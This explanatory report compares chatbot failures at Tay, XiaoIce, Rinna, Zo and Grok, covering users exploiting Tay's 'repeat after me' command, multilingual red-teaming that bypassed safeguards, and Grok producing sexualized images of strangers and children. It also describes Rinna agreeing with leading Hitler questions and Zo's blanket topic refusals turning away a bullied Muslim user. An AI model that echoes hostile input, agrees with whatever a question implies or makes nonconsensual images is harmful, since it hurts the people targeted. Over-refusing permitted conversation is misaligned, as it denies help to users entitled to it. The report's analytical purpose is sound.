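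Most of the worst tweets probably came from Tay repeating what users told it to say, though it also produced some offensive replies by other means. Live learning may have contributed, but the public evidence for it is weak. Microsoft could presumably settle the question from its records.

The two explanations would have different consequences for Tay's other users. If 1,000 people tell a chatbot to repeat a slur, it posts up to 1,000 slurs, but someone asking about music still gets an answer about music. If it also learns from those messages, the person asking about music may get a slur. If Tay only repeated what it was told, XiaoIce's safe record would have been relevant only if XiaoIce had a similar command and people had tried to abuse it. If Tay also learned from its users, even a chatbot with a good record among friendly users could become dangerous to them once enough hostile users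 joined.

### Was the attack coordinated?

Microsoft's explanation changed over two days. In the statement in The Verge's update on the morning of 24 March, Microsoft mentioned learning and inappropriate replies but no organized attack. In another statement that day, it blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", and by 25 March Lee was describing a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. Microsoft may have learned more in the meantime. It also put more of the blame on a small group of outsiders in the later statements, although Lee took full responsibility for failing to foresee the attack.

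There is good evidence that hostile users shared a target. An IEEE Spectrum article in the AI Incident Database reports that a 4chan post linked to Tay's account within hours of its release and urged readers to flood it with racist, misogynistic and anti-Semitic language. The later post with instructions suggests that they also shared a method. BuzzFeed found people on 8chan, a similar site, doing the same thing.

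But many people could have joined in without visiting either site. Tay's replies were public, and anyone who saw one could copy the request that had produced it. BuzzFeed describes the attack growing in this way as Twitter users noticed what others were getting Tay to write. Walker doubted that there had been a coordinated attack. The programmer and essayist Paul Ford, on his site Ftrain (2016), left open whether the participants had acted together or separately.

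The numbers give some support to the doubters. If each of the 315 replies in the /pol/ thread came from a different person, and each person got ten tweets out of Tay, the thread would account for 3,150 tweets, only about 3 percent of the total. 4chan's part in the abuse could still have been large, because there were other threads and most of Tay's tweets may have been harmless.

The attack on Tay was coordinated in the sense that some people chose the same target and shared a way to attack it. There is no good evidence of a fuller plan with leaders, assigned tasks or a timetable. In the earlier version of its entry, MITRE blamed "average users of Twitter" who coordinated, while the later version refers to "adversaries". Both descriptions are too simple, because the attackers were probably a mixture of message board regulars, imitators and people who were just curious whether the trick worked.

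This looser kind of attack is in some ways more worrying for a developer. Once one person had found the command and another had taken five minutes to publish it, using it took no technical skill, and a casual troublemaker could do as much damage as a dedicated enemy.

### What Microsoft could have foreseen

Lee called the failure a "critical oversight" but never identified the vulnerability, as BBC's *Tay* (2016) pointed out. Most observers assumed he meant the "repeat after me" feature. The blog Exploring Possibility Space argued that this was left over from development, when engineers would have wanted a quick way to put text into the program, and that ordinary quality checks should have removed it. BuzzFeed instead described it as a deliberate game. The feature was easy to find. An outsider came across it less than 12 hours after the launch, and a reader of the blog recalled that chat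 programs of the 1990s had allowed similar tricks.

In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue that all learning software has this sort of vulnerability, because its developers cannot know what it will become. They define learning software as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. They conclude that Microsoft should have expected harmful behavior even if it could not have predicted the form. They recommend that developers control what such software first learns from, submit it to something like the review boards that oversee research on people, admit what they do not know about it, and test it for longer than other software.

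Their argument is weaker if Tay mostly repeated what users told it to, because a fixed command that posts any text is an ordinary design fault that conventional testing can find. Even so, several of their recommendations would have helped. For example, closed testing in which people tried to misuse Tay would have had a good chance of exposing the command, whether or not Tay was learning.

Miller and colleagues also apply a definition under which a technology is experimental if there is too little operational experience with it to assess its risks, and they conclude that Tay clearly qualified. Microsoft had a great deal of operational experience with XiaoIce, a related chatbot, in China, but almost none with Tay among hostile Americans. If the company had counted its experience in China as a test of Tay, Tay would have seemed much less experimental than it was.

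They also argue that people at Microsoft should have monitored Tay during its first day to keep the public from seeing the offensive replies. This may have been practical even at Tay's pace of tweeting. At 100 tweets a minute and five seconds to check each one, nine people reading continuously could have kept up on average, though busy periods would have required more people or slower replies. Microsoft instead left Tay running for about four hours after the instructions appeared on /pol/, long enough for some 24,000 tweets at its average rate.

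Lee answered such criticism by saying that developers "cannot fully predict all possible human interactive misuses without learning from mistakes." That is true of subtle attacks, but it is a weak excuse for a command that let strangers choose the exact words Tay would publish.

### The brief return and the lessons Microsoft drew

Lee had promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later, on 30 March, Microsoft accidentally re-released Tay during testing, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Tay posted some tweets about drugs and then got stuck, sending users "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Know Your Meme reports 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, nearly three times the average rate of the first day. Tay had more than 200,000 followers by then, according to Ethics Unwrapped.

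Exploring Possibility Space suspected that someone had hacked the account, but Microsoft told CNBC that it had reactivated Tay by mistake. The message reads like a notice meant for a user who writes too quickly, so a safeguard may have produced the flood. This second failure did not require a hostile user, and it suggests that Microsoft had poor control over when Tay could post. The company took Tay offline again and later released a successor called Zo.

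Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, presented the episode in *Tools and Weapons* (2019), written with Carol Ann Browne, as a lesson about "cross-cultural norms" and the need for stronger safeguards. The events of 23 March support the second lesson more directly. A filter on the text that users told Tay to repeat would have stopped many of the worst tweets, whatever the users' culture. Differences in norms could still help explain why so many people wanted Tay to repeat such text.

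Microsoft had already combined the two ideas in *Responsible bots*, its ten guidelines for developers of conversational AI, published in November 2018. One guideline is to make a chatbot respect relevant cultural norms and to guard it against misuse. The suggested measures include limiting what the chatbot will discuss, so that one built to take pizza orders does not get into race, religion or politics. This advice is sensible for a pizza company but much harder to follow for a chatbot like Tay or XiaoIce, which people use because it will talk about almost anything.

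## User culture: what people in each country did with a chatbot

According to *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016), a company spokesperson called Tay "as much a social and cultural experiment, as it is technical" on the day Microsoft withdrew it. Culture could mean the penalties people face for what they say, what they think a chatbot is for, how they mock things, or the language they write in. Any of these could help explain why Tay failed and XiaoIce did not, but only if it differed between the two groups of users and affected what hostile users tried or managed to do.

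Lili Cheng, whose laboratory at Microsoft developed Tay, spoke about the two launches at a conference in New York in 2016. O'Reilly's *Humanizing AI development* describes her subject as lessons from China and XiaoIce. Eponymous Pickle's *Cultural Differences in Chatbots* (2016) reprints part of The Register's report on the talk. Cheng said that after XiaoIce's success in China, Microsoft decided to try Twitter in the United States. She then asked, "What could go wrong?", and the audience laughed.

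KMWorld's *Picked up from the podium* summarizes Cheng's talk and attributes failures like Tay's to both "cultural hurdles" and "back doors in the software". The wording may be the columnist's rather than Cheng's, but the combination is plausible. The "repeat after me" command was such a back door, and it did harm only because people wanted to use it.

### Penalties for speech

Peter Bright suggested in the technology publication Ars Technica that Chinese censorship had protected XiaoIce, an argument that Santa Clara University quotes. Censors and automatic systems delete forbidden messages, so nobody could teach XiaoIce about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and users hold back because they could lose their accounts. Bright offered this as an intuition, writing only that such control and restraint "may well protect the bot."

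He was right that speech in China was heavily restricted. Fortune (2016) noted that the research group Freedom House had ranked the country last in a survey of internet freedom. But censors mainly target political speech, and most of Tay's notorious tweets were about Jews, Black people and women. Censors may remove some racial abuse too, especially against China's own minorities, but they have much less reason to look for jokes about Hitler.

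*Microsoft's WeChat-based AI bot Xiaobing isn't racist like Tay* (McEleny, 2016) reports that Charlie Custer, an editor at the news site Tech in Asia, used WeChat to send XiaoIce some of the same provocative messages that users had sent Tay. This is probably the test that MSPoweruser described. XiaoIce resisted the provocations better than Tay had, although some of its answers made Custer doubt its sophistication. Since the messages were much the same, the difference probably came from the chatbots rather than their users. The test cannot show how many Chinese users would have sent such messages on their own.

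The claim that users held back is harder to assess. Some users provoked chatbots, or at least shared the results, even on politics, the subject where Chinese users had the most to fear. Before Tencent took XiaoIce and BabyQ offline in 2017, someone asked BabyQ whether it loved the Communist Party and it answered no, according to Fortune (2017), and users shared screenshots of XiaoIce's political answers. These users may have been a small minority.

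Japan is another difficulty for Bright's argument. By July 2018, the Japanese version of XiaoIce had been running for about three years in a country without comparable censorship. It may have produced offensive replies, but its survival shows that a chatbot of this type could last for years without censors.

Penalties may have affected Microsoft more than its users. McEleny suggests that XiaoIce was resilient partly because WeChat had banned it in 2014 over privacy and foul language, and Microsoft then worked closely with WeChat to make it safer. Tencent stressed spam and privacy at the time, so it is uncertain whether foul language was a reason for the ban. McEleny's explanation still fits XiaoIce's topic filters, because a company that risks losing access to its users has a strong reason to block anything troublesome.

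If the chatbot stayed safe in China because users held back, Microsoft could not bring that protection to the United States with Tay. If it stayed safe because of Microsoft's filters, the company could have built similar ones in English, provided that it knew what Americans would try.

### What people wanted from XiaoIce

Many people were fond of XiaoIce, and censorship doesn't explain why, since a ban on political speech gives nobody a reason to tell a chatbot about a breakup. Most of XiaoIce's conversations were about private matters, according to the Microsoft manager who wrote about it in Nautilus, and they peaked close to midnight. ClickZ, a marketing trade publication, reported that around 25 percent of users had told XiaoIce "I love you." Some of them were surely joking or curious about the answer, but Spencer found a room in Microsoft's Beijing offices set aside for gifts from fans,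 so at least some of the affection was real.

Santa Clara University proposes an indirect link to censorship, in which people who must often censor themselves may find a chatbot's inauthentic voice less jarring. This idea is speculative and fits poorly with how personal many of the conversations were.

Information Today's *Potty mouthed bot grounded* quotes Microsoft as saying that it designed Tay to entertain people through "casual and playful conversation". That design invited a different kind of use, because people looking for entertainment may enjoy a chatbot most when it breaks, whereas people looking for a companion have a reason to be kind to it, or at least to keep it working.

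Even so, a chatbot that most users love can still have many hostile users. If a quarter of XiaoIce's 40 million users had professed love for it and only 1 in 1,000 had wanted to make it say something vile, it would have had 10 million admirers and 40,000 hostile users. The /pol/ thread that helped start the attack on Tay drew 315 replies. XiaoIce's popularity is therefore evidence about its typical user, but it can't show that China had too few hostile users for a similar attack.

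### An experiment on how people describe chatbots

Users' expectations also depend on how a company describes its product. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) asked why XiaoIce had won millions of users while Tay, which they believed used the same technology, had attracted trolls. They doubted that culture fully explained the difference, because other chatbots had been treated very differently within a single culture. They proposed that the difference came partly from the metaphor attached to each chatbot, a short description that suggests what it is like.

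To test this, they told American crowdworkers that a travel-booking bot was modeled on a certain kind of person. The descriptions differed in warmth and competence, as other crowdworkers had rated them:

| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| High warmth | Toddler | Trained professional travel assistant |
| Low warmth | Inexperienced teenager | Shrewd travel executive |

Another group received no description. Each participant then planned a trip from Montreal by text chat, choosing a hotel and two flights. Five customer-support workers, not a bot, wrote the replies using a fixed database of hotels and flights, without knowing which description a participant had read. This let the researchers change what people expected while keeping the service roughly the same.

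The first experiment had 140 participants, after the researchers removed 13 who suspected that they were talking to a human. People who had expected low competence were more willing to keep using the service than those who had expected high competence (4.25 against 3.42 on a scale of 1 to 5), and more willing to cooperate with it (4.39 against 3.69). Most likely, the human playing the chatbot did better than people expected of a toddler and slightly worse than they expected of an expert.

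Warmth is more relevant to XiaoIce and Tay. People who expected a warm bot because of its description rated their willingness to cooperate at 4.23, compared with 3.85 for those who expected a cold one. They also wrote more, averaging 101 words compared with 82, and chatted for about four minutes longer. But the two groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of words they used, such as words for positive and negative emotions.

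A second experiment, with 120 participants, tested descriptions of the bot at five levels of competence, plus a group given no description. The bot described as a toddler again did best, scoring 4.42 for willingness to keep using the service, while the one described as a trained professional scored 3.35. In a third study, 80 people only read a description and said how likely they were to try the bot. They preferred the bots described as competent by 2.95 to 1.50, so a description that attracts people can also make them more likely to be disappointed when they use the bot.

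The researchers then had 50 crowdworkers rate the published descriptions of five real chatbots. The crowdworkers rated Tay's description, which included the phrase "zero chill", very low in warmth and XiaoIce's high. *How to Build a Likable Chatbot*, Krishna's article for Stanford HAI, presents this as consistent with Tay's trolls and XiaoIce's millions of friendly users, but the research paper warns against concluding that metaphors alone were responsible.

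The caution is justified. One of the phrases used to describe XiaoIce, "Empathetic social chatbot", comes from the title of its developers' 2018 English-language paper. Chinese users had been talking to XiaoIce for four years by then, and few of them can have formed their expectations from it. The comparison also includes the chatbot Mitsuku. Raters found its description warm, but up to 30 percent of the messages it received were antisocial. Khadpe and colleagues attribute this to Mitsuku's unusually high projected competence. They may be right, but with only five chatbots and two qualities to choose from, it is easy to find an explanation for each case.

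The experiment has little bearing on hostile users. Participants earned $4 for a set task, and the researchers discarded data from anyone who did not follow the instructions. Nobody had a reason to make the bot produce a slur, and the human operating it would presumably have refused. A warm description might discourage someone undecided about being rude, but someone trying to embarrass Microsoft might find a sweet, trusting character an even better target.

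### How Microsoft chose XiaoIce's persona

Microsoft and Scatter Lab presented all three chatbots as young women of about the same age, although the Nautilus article gives XiaoIce's age as 17 rather than 18. International Business Times asked whether Tay would have provoked the same abuse as a powerful man or a sweet old grandmother. It might not have, since Khadpe and colleagues cite earlier research in which people dehumanized female robots more than male ones. But all three chatbots shared this persona, so it could help explain their different fates only in combination with something else, such as Tay's brasher manner or, as in the Korean dispute over Luda, the way a particular society treats young women.

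Zhou and colleagues report that to design XiaoIce's persona for WeChat, Microsoft's developers collected conversations between people, covering millions of users. They labeled each user as having a "desired" persona or not, depending on whether the person's conversations contained things such as inappropriate requests, swearing or bullying. Most users with the desired persona were young women, so the developers gave XiaoIce the persona of an 18-year-old girl.

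This is a reasonable way to choose whom a chatbot should imitate, but it is weak evidence that young women were especially polite. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 users are young women, and that 1 in 10 users swears or bullies, regardless of age and sex. Young women would then make up 540 of the 900 desired users, or 60 percent, the same as their share of all users. To tell whether young women behaved better, we would need to compare the share of desired users among them with the share among everyone else.

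The selection also excluded the users who mattered most for safety. People who swore and bullied could not serve as models for XiaoIce, but they could still write to it, and their conversations contained examples of what hostile users might send. Basing a persona on polite people affects how a chatbot talks, and perhaps how some people treat it, but it does not prepare the chatbot for users who are hostile anyway.

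The developers did not expect one persona to suit everyone, so they designed different ones for different regions, each based on a large-scale analysis of conversations. By the same reasoning, an analysis of who swore on WeChat would have been a poor predictor of who would swear at Tay on Twitter and what they would swear about.

### Customs of mockery

People mocked chatbots in every country where these three ran. The journalist who asked XiaoIce in 2014 about the insults it received also asked what would happen if its "father" left it unattended. XiaoIce replied, "Don't try to stir up trouble, what do you want?" Many of the Luda screenshots that Cho and colleagues collected also contained hostile talk. This evidence isn't enough to compare rates of hostility between countries fairly, but it counts against the idea that Americans were unusual in wanting to torment a chatbot.

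The two countries differed more clearly in what people tried to make the chatbots say. Tay's attackers wanted it to praise Hitler, while the Chinese screenshots of 2017 showed chatbots making disloyal remarks about the Party and the country. In each case, people shared what would most embarrass the company behind the chatbot. A chatbot that criticized the Chinese government would hardly embarrass an American company at home.

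If this is right, mockery follows local taboos, and a chatbot with a safe record in one country has mainly been tested on that country's taboos. XiaoIce's developers had good reason to prepare for questions about Tiananmen, but less reason to prepare for thousands of people trying to make it repeat Nazi slogans. Custer's few messages tested it much less than those thousands of people would have.

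### Differences within a country

XiaoIce and Tay each had both harmless and abusive conversations, so we can't conclude that the Chinese were kind to chatbots and Americans were cruel. Chinese users both confided in XiaoIce at midnight and insulted it, and sometimes the same person may have done both on different nights. Tay had harmless conversations before 4chan users found it, and because 4chan is anonymous, it isn't clear how many of Tay's attackers were American.

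According to Spencer, Microsoft's next American chatbot, Zo, ran on the same framework as XiaoIce. It was still in service in July 2018, almost two years after its release. If Tay had failed because of something about Americans in general, Zo should have failed quickly too. But the comparison is imperfect because Microsoft had learned from Tay, described Zo more warmly ("Always down to chat"), and offered it on Facebook Messenger, where conversations are less public than on Twitter. Any of these changes could have helped Zo even if its users were no different from Tay's.

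Comparing countries also mixes up several differences. XiaoIce's users and Tay's differed in nationality, language, the service they used, and probably age, since Microsoft aimed Tay at people aged 18 to 24. Tracy was unsurprised by Tay's racism because Tay had learned about human nature from Twitter (*In Contrast to Tay, Microsoft's Chinese Chatbot, Xiaolce, Is Actually Pleasant*). That is a complaint about the users of one service, most of whom had never written to Tay, and it would be unfair as a description of all of them.

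### Language

Language is the easiest part of culture to test separately, because researchers can give the same chatbot the same request in several languages. These tests do not depend on who uses the chatbot, so any difference in the results must come from the language, the translation or how the researchers score the answers.

Government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom ran such a test together, which *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes in full. Singapore led the work and tested two language models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The participants also wanted to find out how well a language model could judge the answers compared with humans.

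*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports a test of two models with more than 6,000 translated prompts. An AI model scored the answers and human annotators checked them. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points. The models sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave part of a set of harmful instructions.

The 31-point gap is between two models in Kiswahili, so it shows that the choice of model can matter a great deal to Kiswahili speakers. It doesn't measure how much less safe either model was in Kiswahili than in English. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

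Tests in Singapore compare languages more directly. In the country's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge, testers tried to get past the safeguards of language models and succeeded more often in regional languages than in English, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026). Because the testers were looking for weaknesses, the challenge was closer to hostile use of a chatbot than a fixed list of prompts is. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) also reports serious gaps when testers tried to draw toxic output from several models in Singlish, the English-based vernacular of Singapore, and in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The tests covered conversation, question answering and the writing of longer texts.

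XiaoIce and Tay worked differently from modern language models, but the results for those models are still relevant. A modern language model uses the same underlying program in every language, but its safeguards may still weaken when the language changes. Moving a chatbot like XiaoIce from Chinese to English also meant replacing its stored sentences and lists of forbidden words, so its record in Chinese should have been considered an even less reliable guide to how it would behave in English.

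Translated prompts also have a weakness, because they test for one group's idea of harm in another group's language. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* points out that Kenya did not choose the models or define the measures, so the Kiswahili findings came from a list of harms that others had written. Such a test can detect dangerous instructions in Kiswahili, but it may miss an insult that only a Kenyan would recognize.

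## Platform: where the chatbot speaks and who sees it

A platform is the service through which people reach a chatbot, including its rules on who can see a conversation, who can join it and what happens to accounts that misbehave. XiaoIce ran mostly on WeChat, QQ and Weibo, while nearly everything the public knows about Tay happened on Twitter, so many people blamed Twitter for Tay's failure. SoraNews24 (2016), an English-language site about Japan, called Twitter "radioactive Internet badlands". But the same article praised Microsoft's Japanese chatbot Rinna, which was also on Twitter, for staying civil.

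### Five properties that change the threat

Platforms differ most obviously in whether replies are public. A public reply gives a hostile user an audience, which Harvard's analysis of Tay calls a "public payoff" for malice. It also shows other users which request worked, which helped the abuse of Tay spread. In a private chat, only one person sees a slur, and a hostile user who sees one has usually requested it.

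Some platforms also let people bring a chatbot into a stranger's conversation, so a hostile user can choose both the victim and the wording. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people who tag its account on X (formerly Twitter). For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in the last week of 2025. About 95 percent were replies, and in 97.5 percent of those replies, the person tagging Grok had not written the original post.

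The kind of account people use matters because it affects what they could lose by misusing a chatbot. Someone who uses one account for family, work and payments has a reason not to risk a ban, and using a real name adds the risk that an employer will find out. Someone who can quickly open a new account has neither worry. There is little evidence that these risks deter abuse. Bouchaud found a face in only 30 percent of the profile pictures of people who asked Grok for images, but did not compare them with other X users, who may show their faces just as rarely. Luda's users abused it on Facebook Messenger, even though many people use their real names there.

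Moderation also depends on the platform, because the developer controls what the chatbot says while the platform's operator controls the accounts. Microsoft could delete Tay's tweets, but only Twitter could suspend the people provoking them. Tencent could remove XiaoIce from WeChat without Microsoft's consent. Grok's developer, xAI, also owned X, so no separate operator could overrule it.

The last property is whether one user's input can reach another user. Live learning makes this possible, and human review can prevent it. Mind Matters (2018) quotes Lauren Kunze, chief executive of Pandorabots, the company behind the chatbot Mitsuku. She said its bots could remember details within one conversation, but a human supervisor had to approve anything new before other users could see it. She also claimed that people from 4chan had tried several times to corrupt Mitsuku and failed. Kunze was defending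 her own product, but the safeguard should work as long as the supervisors are careful.

A platform can spread one user's words even if the chatbot learns nothing. When someone on Twitter told Tay to repeat a slur, Tay's followers could see it at once.

### Tay on Kik and GroupMe

Tay should be ideal for comparing platforms, because the same chatbot ran on several of them on the same day. According to Know Your Meme, it answered people on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe, and on Twitter through both public replies and direct messages. Microsoft had also set up accounts on Facebook and Instagram, but Tay did not respond to users there.

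Almost nothing is known about how Tay behaved off Twitter. The usual figure of 96,000 messages covers only tweets. The 4chan users who attacked Tay posted screenshots from Kik and GroupMe as well as from Twitter, so hostile users reached it on the private apps too. Know Your Meme does not specify how many screenshots came from each service or what Tay wrote in them.

The lack of reported scandals on Kik is weak evidence that Tay behaved well there. Reporters could search Tay's tweets but not its private chats, so even a much higher harm rate on Kik than on Twitter could have gone unnoticed.

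The "repeat after me" command would have mattered much less in a private chat. If it worked on Kik, a user who told Tay to repeat a slur would have been the only person to see the reply. On Twitter, the same exchange became a public statement from an account that Microsoft ran, which made the fault international news.

### XiaoIce in groups and on Weibo

XiaoIce also spoke in group chats, where people who never chose to talk to a chatbot still saw its replies. Zhou and colleagues report that users added it to 1.5 million chat groups within 72 hours of its launch. The software needed a classifier to work out whether someone was addressing XiaoIce or another person.

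XiaoIce's first time in group chats was brief, because Tencent deleted it from WeChat three days after the launch. Group use continued in some form, since the developers later built features for groups, including a tongue-twister game. Many chat groups are made up of friends, classmates or colleagues, and a member who made XiaoIce say something vile would have had to face the others afterward. That may have discouraged some people from trying, but the developers published no comparison of group and private conversations.

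Weibo is a better comparison with Twitter because strangers can read its posts. XiaoIce drew complaints about flirting and insults in its first month on Weibo, but nothing on the scale of Tay's failure, and it was still in service there when Tay appeared. A public chatbot can therefore stay in service for a long time, although Weibo's moderation, users and language may all have helped.

Users also made private conversations public. They posted millions of XiaoIce sessions and, later, screenshots of Luda's replies on Messenger. Sharing a screenshot takes an extra step, and whoever shares it can crop out the request that produced the reply. But the developer can't delete it. Microsoft removed Tay's offensive tweets, but according to *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot*, many continued to circulate as screenshots.

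### What happened to Rinna

Rinna had the persona of a Japanese schoolgirl. Wu, Ito and colleagues (2016), who developed it at Microsoft Japan, describe it as an official account on the messaging service LINE that used a ranking model to choose its replies. They write that all of its language came from public websites through Microsoft's search engine Bing, but SoraNews24 believed that Rinna had learned from its Japanese users.

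By March 2016, Rinna had been talking to people on Twitter as well as LINE for a couple of months, according to Kotaku. Rinna complained about hay fever and talked excitedly about anime. SoraNews24 reported that the chatbot was so lifelike and polite that many people wondered whether a human was operating it.

Then the news about Tay reached Japan, and within a day people on Twitter were asking Rinna about Hitler. Kotaku found no earlier questions like these. Some of Rinna's answers were nonsense about green onions, but when one user wrote "Praise Hitler", it answered that it loved him. It also agreed when people asked whether it respected Hitler or thought he was a god. When another user asked whether it hated Hitler, it said it did.

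Rinna seems to have agreed with whatever the question implied. Users didn't have to teach it to do this over many conversations, so it probably had the same weakness during the months when it was civil on Twitter. Neither the chatbot nor the platform had noticeably changed that day, and the users were still mostly Japanese, but they had heard of a new game to play with a chatbot.

Kotaku's evidence is a handful of tweets, and nobody outside Microsoft could check whether people were asking the same questions privately on LINE. Rinna did not turn out like Tay. Months later, Splinter's *Microsoft's Japanese schoolgirl AI has fallen into a deep, creepy depression* mentioned Rinna's remarks about Hitler but described the chatbot as mostly upbeat and friendly.

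Rinna's apparent depression was probably a publicity stunt, so it is poor evidence that users had corrupted the chatbot. In October 2016, Rinna's new blog turned despairing and ended with the wish to disappear. Brown reported in *Microsoft Japan's A.I. Teenage Chatbot Grows Depressed* that Microsoft had given Rinna the blog just before the chatbot was due to appear in a television show, and that the blog had the same name as a series of strange tales.

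### Zo and the topics it refused

Microsoft changed both the platform and the chatbot when it replaced Tay. In December 2016, it let people try the replacement, Zo, on Kik, a private messaging app. Entrepreneur attributed this choice to Tay's public failure on Twitter. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* reports that Zo also refused to discuss Brexit, Black Lives Matter or Hillary Clinton. When asked whether Donald Trump was racist, it answered, "that kinda language is just not a good look."

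Neither precaution stopped Zo from telling a BuzzFeed News reporter in 2017 that the Quran was "very violent", although Microsoft had programmed it to avoid religion. Microsoft said it had taken action to stop such replies and, according to Entrepreneur, did not claim this time that an organized group was responsible. A single private conversation had exposed the fault, which the reporter then made public.

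The refusals also hurt people who meant no harm. In Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin describes telling Zo that she sometimes got bullied. It replied with sympathy and asked what had happened. When she wrote that she sometimes got bullied for being Muslim, it replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. Microsoft answered that it was developing Zo "safely and respectfully" and using checks and balances.

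Zo therefore made opposite mistakes about the same religion. It refused a harmless message because of one word, and it gave an offensive opinion that its filter should have blocked. If 1 in 1,000 people who mention Islam to a chatbot wants to provoke it, a filter that refuses them all turns away 999 people to stop one. This might be reasonable on a public platform, where one reply can reach millions, but it is harder to justify in a private chat.

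Blunt avoidance can also make a chatbot dull. When a reader asked about Zo, the Harvard analysis's author wondered why anyone would talk to it about arbitrary subjects knowing the answers wouldn't be interesting.

The topic limits may still help explain why Zo lasted far longer than Tay, but Microsoft introduced them when it moved to a private platform, so their separate effect is unknown. The Quran remark shows that private chat is not safe in itself.

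### Grok's mild record in early 2025

Almost nine years after Tay, xAI put Grok on the same platform with roughly the same public reply function. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied a random sample of 169,137 requests and replies from 7 March to 28 May 2025, the first three months in which people could summon Grok on X. They used a language model to sort the requests by purpose. More than half sought information or asked whether a claim was true, and only 0.4 percent were harassment. Typical image requests were to turn a photo into a cartoon or make a car black.

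*@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of more than a million tweets involving Grok, similarly shows that people often asked Grok to settle arguments about elections, wars and social controversies. According to the paper, most earlier collections came from private chats, and people behave very differently in public.

Although 0.4 percent is a small share of the sample, it is still almost 700 requests. The researchers also had to leave out exchanges in which someone had deleted a post, which probably removed some of the worst, so these figures may have made Grok's public replies look safer than they were. In the month the sample ended, the news site 404 Media reported in a headline that Grok would "Remove Her Clothes" in public on X; the report is listed in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). The weakness was therefore known before exploiting it became a craze.

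### The image requests of December and January

In late December 2025, many X users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs or put them in bikinis. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many.

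Three groups independently examined what the images showed. The second row of the table gives figures from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, as reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

| Source | Dates of images | Images examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 | At least 41 percent were sexualized images of women, or about 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
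| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 | 65 percent were sexualized images of men, women or children, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 | 53 percent contained people in minimal attire |

The estimates differ partly because the three groups defined sexualized images differently. The Center counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, while Conger and colleagues counted only women and chose a cautious figure. None of the groups measured consent, so some of the images may show people who asked for them. Still, even the lowest estimate is very large, and the three groups used different samples.

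The Center's best-known figure, more than 23,000 sexualized images of children, is an estimate based on 101 such images in its sample. If the sample was random, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 because of sampling error alone. This uncertainty does not make the finding much less serious.

Two other counts are much lower than 4.4 million images in nine days, an average of almost 490,000 a day. Firstpost reports that Peryton Intelligence, a digital forensics firm, put the peak at nearly 200,000 requests on 2 January. Peryton may have seen only some of the requests, or one request may have produced several images. Indicator reports that the company Copyleaks found about one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute on 31 December. Copyleaks called its estimate, which covered only the images it observed, conservative.

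Bouchaud's examples show the harm strangers can do when they can summon a chatbot in reply to someone else's post. Teenagers, most of them girls, posted pictures of themselves with innocent requests, such as asking Grok to show them as a ballerina. Other users then replied with sexual or degrading requests about the same pictures, and Grok complied. The teenagers had chosen to use Grok, but they could not control what others asked it to do with their pictures.

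### Restrictions and regulators

On 8 January, X limited Grok's image creation on the platform to paying users. Grok's replies were still public, but the number of images fell sharply. About a week later, X announced that nobody could ask Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing anymore. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for pictures of people in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

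Removing the existing images went more slowly. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could open it.

Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded illegal content. But X had a reason to welcome the traffic. On 6 January, its head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

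Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, lists the duties X may have broken, including reassessing risks before making any significant change to its service. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the case.

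The European Commission's investigation was still open in December 2026, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examined the three annual risk reports that X had published under EU law. None of them assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as "low risk". Because the reports left out Grok, that rating was of little use in judging the risk on a platform where anyone could tell Grok to edit a stranger's photograph.

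### What the public replies added

People could already make such images without Grok. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied a 4chan board where people ask others to make sexual images, often of someone they know of. In 41 days, the researchers collected 80,366 posts with images or videos, not all of them AI-generated. To get an image there, a person had to find the board, upload a photograph and wait for someone else to make the image.

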